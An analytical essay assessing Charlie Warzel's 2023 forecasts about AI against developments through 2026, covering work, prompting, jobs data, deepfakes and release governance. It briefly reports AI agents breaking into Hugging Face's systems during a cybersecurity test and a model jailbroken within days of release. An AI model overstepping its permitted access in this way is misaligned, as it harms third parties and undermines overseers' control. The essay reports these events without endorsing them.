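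Warzel had little patience with confident talk of extinction. In an opinion piece, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. Warzel called the piece "bananas". The figures came from a survey of AI researchers, and The Daily Beast reports that only 3 percent of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question. That is too few to show what half the field believes, though it doesn't show that the risk is low either.

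In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, Warzel was a guest on a Radio Atlantic episode about such warnings, titled "AI Won't Really Kill Us All, Will It?"

Some critics suspect that AI companies gain from frightening people. Hendrix wrote in 2023 that rumours of a dangerous breakthrough were a marketing boost for OpenAI, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Later reporting counts against the marketing theory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the laboratories were in a panic about how much the public disliked AI, and that horror stories in the media had left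 them unsure how to show its benefits. It adds that this worry predated new public warnings from people inside Anthropic, who thought AI might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Lennard may still be right that such warnings distract people, but that would not make them false.

### Who decides in 2026

Warzel's claim that competition leads companies to release what they have is too strong as a general rule. Despite competition, OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But the decision was OpenAI's own, and it released a successor in November.

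The American government now takes part as well. Under an executive order from June 2026, companies can voluntarily give it access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June, and people got around its safeguards within days. According to Schneier's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the government used its export-control powers three days after the release to bar foreigners from the model, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Access returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, although the order says it doesn't require licensing. Warzel wanted someone other than the companies to have a say, but he also wanted openness,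 and this informal system offers very little because the public can't read its rules.

AI systems can also do harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Warzel's argument is about what companies release to the public, and a rule about release dates would not have prevented the break-in.

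Most Americans now share his unease about the pace of AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. That concern doesn't seem to have stopped people from using the products. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*.

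Warzel asked who would pay for the computing, and so far the answer seems to be mostly the large technology companies and their investors. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, chiefly on data centres and equipment, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). Alphabet alone planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, more than five times the $36 billion a year that once seemed an alarming price for adding a chatbot to Google's search engine. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they take in, so they have a strong reason to get each new model to paying customers quickly.

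## What he expected for work and everyday life

Warzel avoided forecasting what the models would become, but he did guess how they would affect people's daily work. Between February and May 2023, he suggested that instructing machines could become a vital skill, that most people would encounter AI in their office software, and that it would give them more busywork.

### Prompting as a job skill

Warzel's claim in *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century* is more cautious than the headline. He writes that talking effectively to machines could be one of the century's vital skills if AI's evangelists are right about how far the tools will spread.

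His main example is a book report on *Animal Farm*. Someone who just asks ChatGPT for five paragraphs will get something forgettable and perhaps inaccurate. It helps to write the opening paragraph and ask ChatGPT to continue. He suggests it is even better to ask for elegant, college-level prose that draws on the novel's history and cites Orwell's essay "Why I Write" when explaining his style.

The extra detail works because the model continues from whatever the prompt contains. After a bare request, the most likely continuation resembles an average school report. Mentioning "Why I Write" makes the model more likely to use the language of Orwell criticism. In that essay, Orwell says *Animal Farm* was the first book in which he consciously tried to combine a political purpose with an artistic one, which is useful for a report on his style. But only someone who already knows about the essay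 can ask for it, which means that much of the skill in Warzel's example is knowledge of Orwell.

Dan Shipper, an entrepreneur who used ChatGPT to help write his blog posts, told Warzel much the same. For example, he would ask it to summarise utilitarianism, then check and rewrite the summary. This saved him a step, he said, "but only if I know what I'm talking about".

Other examples in the article depend on the quirks of particular programs. The writer Meg Conley had found that the image generator Midjourney emphasised the girl over the colour if she typed "girl" before "red". One striking picture came from a prompt that named two pieces of 3-D graphics software and ended in a string of settings. Warzel and his eight-year-old nephew never got their picture of a surfing flea right, because Warzel's changes made the flea too realistic and frightened the boy. Some people were selling prompts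 online, but the sixth-most-popular seller on one marketplace had earned only about 800 euros in roughly five months.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, had already added prompting to his classes, but he suggested to Warzel that people might need it only until AI could work out what they wanted from a rough request. Warzel thought he could be right. Search engines had once worked best for experts who knew the special operators, until Google got better at handling clumsy queries.

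Mollick's caution about the quirks soon proved justified. In autumn 2023 OpenAI built its image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT, so users could type a short request and ChatGPT would write the detailed prompt. Companies briefly advertised for prompt engineers, and Anthropic offered one up to $335,000 a year. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete".

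People still need to know their subject, explain what they want and check the result. These skills probably matter more now that an AI agent may work for hours on a single instruction, because a vague one can waste all that work. But anyone who has briefed an architect or a new colleague needed them too, so it is hard to call them new.

### Office software and middle managers

Shipper compared prompting ChatGPT to managing a bright, eager junior employee who makes subtle mistakes and bluffs when he doesn't know the answer. A month later, in "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?", Warzel suggested that office workers in general might become middle managers of AI tools.

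Warzel expected most people to come across AI tools without looking for them. He told Thompson that "Uncle Steve or Aunt Molly" would encounter AI through an employer's software. OpenAI was working with the consultancy Bain to bring its models to large clients such as Coca-Cola, and Slack was developing a feature to summarise long threads. Google and Microsoft had both just announced AI for their office programs, which Warzel compared to the autocorrect already in Gmail.

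The companies delivered quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that by the end of August 2023 Google was charging $30 a month for Duet AI, which helped people write in Docs and Gmail, and was testing a tool to summarise meetings. Starting in November, Microsoft charged businesses the same for its version. At that price an employer had to decide who needed it, whereas anyone could use the basic ChatGPT for free.

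This may be one reason so many people went straight to the chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, including students and people at home, and nobody knows where each of them first encountered AI. Still, Warzel seems to have underestimated how many Uncle Steves would simply open ChatGPT.

His guess about middle managers has come closest to the truth in programming. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

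Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the tool and employs people who know it unusually well. Writing 45 times as much code also doesn't produce proportionally more useful software. Nobody can closely read 45 times as much code as they did two years earlier, so an engineer in this position has to decide what to check and what to trust. People who manage employees do this too, but they can usually hold an employee responsible for a mistake.

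### More busywork

In May 2023 Warzel published "Here's How AI Will Come for Your Job". According to *Seen & Heard*, a podcast from Australia's Centre for Public Christianity, he expected a boring apocalypse in which AI would overfill people's inboxes and give them more mind-numbing tasks rather than take their jobs.

The argument depends on who benefits from efficiency. A tool that halves the time a task takes gives the worker free time only if nobody responds by asking for twice as much work. When the task is communication, saving one person time can also create work for others.

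Suppose each member of a ten-person team sends five written updates a day to everyone else. An update takes ten minutes to write and one minute to read, so each person spends 50 minutes writing and 45 minutes reading. If AI cuts the writing time to two minutes and everyone still sends five updates, the daily total falls from 95 minutes to 55. But if writing becomes so easy that everyone sends twenty, each person spends 40 minutes writing and three hours reading, over two hours more in total than before AI.

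Email had a similar effect. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that email made messages so easy to write and send that people sent far more of them, to more recipients. It expects AI to intensify workplace communication in the same way, not replace it. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport describes people bouncing ideas back and forth with chatbots and producing drafts of memos and slides that are often too sloppy to use. Each small task seems to go faster, but he doubts these are the right parts of a job to speed up.

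The team could also let AI read the updates. One program would then turn a few notes into a page, and another would turn the page back into notes. That would save time, but it would make people wonder why they needed the page. In *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button* (2023), Mollick describes noticing this problem when he tried the new "Help me write" button in Google Docs. People had treated writing as a sign of the time and effort behind it, and the button ended that. He expected a large gain in productivity along with a crisis of meaning in many organisations.

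The evidence so far suggests a smaller change than either freedom or a flood of busywork. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of workers, including some who didn't use them, such as teachers who now had to look for AI-written homework. Neither earnings nor hours had changed noticeably. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common, and they didn't measure how boring the new tasks were.

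### Guesses for the next few months

The March essay also includes some guesses about the next few months. A guess deserves more credit if it could easily have been wrong.

He guessed that some people would lose their call-centre jobs to chatbots. Within four months Suumit Shah, who runs the Indian company Dukaan, announced that he had replaced 90 percent of his support staff with one. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States was about to close its helpline and offer a chatbot called Tessa, but took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023 after it gave users dieting advice. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, then began hiring people again in 2025 because quality had suffered. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI had let him cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The guess was specific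 enough to test, and it came true, although executives have reasons to exaggerate such figures.

Warzel also expected legal disputes over AI co-authorship, which could mean at least two things. One is a dispute over documents that lawyers write with AI. In June 2023 a federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited invented cases. Halpern quotes one of them as saying, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases." The other is a dispute over who owns work that a person makes with AI. In February 2023 the US Copyright Office had already refused to protect the Midjourney images in Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, though it protected Kashtanova's text and arrangement. Both kinds of dispute have continued, so Warzel's guess was right on either reading, but its ambiguity also made it more likely to be right.

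The copyright suits Warzel expected had already begun. A group of artists sued the makers of several image generators in January 2023, and the photo agency Getty Images sued one of them soon afterwards. He needed only to assume that more would follow. The comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI that July, and The New York Times did so in December. Predicting how much money was at stake would have taken more foresight. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

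Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) were a similarly safe guess, because people had been making them since 2017. Within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the pope in a white puffer coat had spread widely. On 22 May 2023, American share prices dipped briefly after a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon appeared.

In April 2026, on his podcast *Galaxy Brain*, Warzel and the reporter Tiffany Hsu discussed the danger of AI-generated influencers, which were selling supplements on social media. Many viewers had become too tired to care whether the person on the screen was real, whereas in 2023 people had worried that deepfakes would fool everyone.

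His last guess, that AI would bring small conveniences and small harms, was too vague to prove wrong, since almost any popular product brings both. If anything, "small" understated the harms. By August 2025, Warzel was writing about people who had suffered delusional breakdowns after forming relationships with chatbots.

### What happened to jobs

Warzel's May essay played down job losses, a view economists can now test. They call an occupation "exposed" to AI if the models could do many of its tasks, then compare exposed occupations with others over time. AI's effect is hard to isolate because other things have also changed since ChatGPT appeared. Interest rates, for example, rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and may have hit some exposed industries especially hard.

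*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that US employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. The researchers' earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a gap of 13 percent. For that paper, they used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and compared workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm, so that they wouldn't mistake a firm's bad year for an effect of AI.

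The Banque de France also found, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others. It found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both results are consistent with employers keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

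Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. This doesn't contradict the American result, because a general slump in hiring can hide a smaller effect of AI, and the effect may differ between countries.

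Warzel's prediction therefore seems roughly right so far for people who already had office jobs in 2023, but it fits people who were still at school much less well. An employer can give junior work to AI without dismissing anyone, but a graduate looking for that work may never get an office job.

A company can also grow while it automates work. Shipper's company, Every, titled a podcast episode "We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount". Every writes about AI and sells AI products, so it was likely to grow during an AI boom and isn't a good guide to what would happen at an insurance company. But its example illustrates why nobody can estimate job losses just by counting the tasks that AI takes over.

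### Waiting for a shoe to drop

Warzel published "The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT" in November 2025, on ChatGPT's third anniversary. In a passage that Briefly reproduces, he credits the product with making the "oracular chatbot" the main way people use language models. But he describes the result mostly in terms of mood, writing that AI had built "a world that is perpetually waiting for a shoe to drop", a line Semafor quotes.

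This was probably an accurate description of how people felt about their jobs. Executives kept predicting huge job losses while most workers went on doing more or less the same job as before. But it fits some people less well, such as a support worker whom Salesforce had already replaced by then and who was no longer waiting to see what would happen.

Warzel went back to his middle-manager idea in April 2026, in an episode of *Galaxy Brain* titled "Is AI Going to Turn Us All Into Middle Managers?". His guests, Johnathan and Melissa Nightingale, train managers for a living and had seen how companies were and were not adopting the tools. They discussed the gap between the hype and what was happening in offices, and whether bosses who relied too heavily on AI were getting worse at their jobs. One speaker said that people care about doing work they believe in with people they care about, and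 that AI companies' marketing doesn't predict how they react when they lose this, according to Briefly's *Is AI Going to Turn Us All Into Middle Managers?*

In May he told listeners that coding agents had transformed many programmers' jobs, but that the same was not true of every industry, especially creative ones. In *What's the AI Endgame?*, Warzel calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 study that Mollick co-wrote. In the study, 758 consultants worked on business tasks, and some of the consultants used GPT-4. The model improved their work on most tasks. On one problem the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

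Warzel extended the phrase to the public conversation about AI. Some people were setting up swarms of bots to run their computers, while others were more worried about the price of gas and found such talk bewildering. He described a spreading "AI malaise", a feeling that too much was happening too quickly and "without most people's say".
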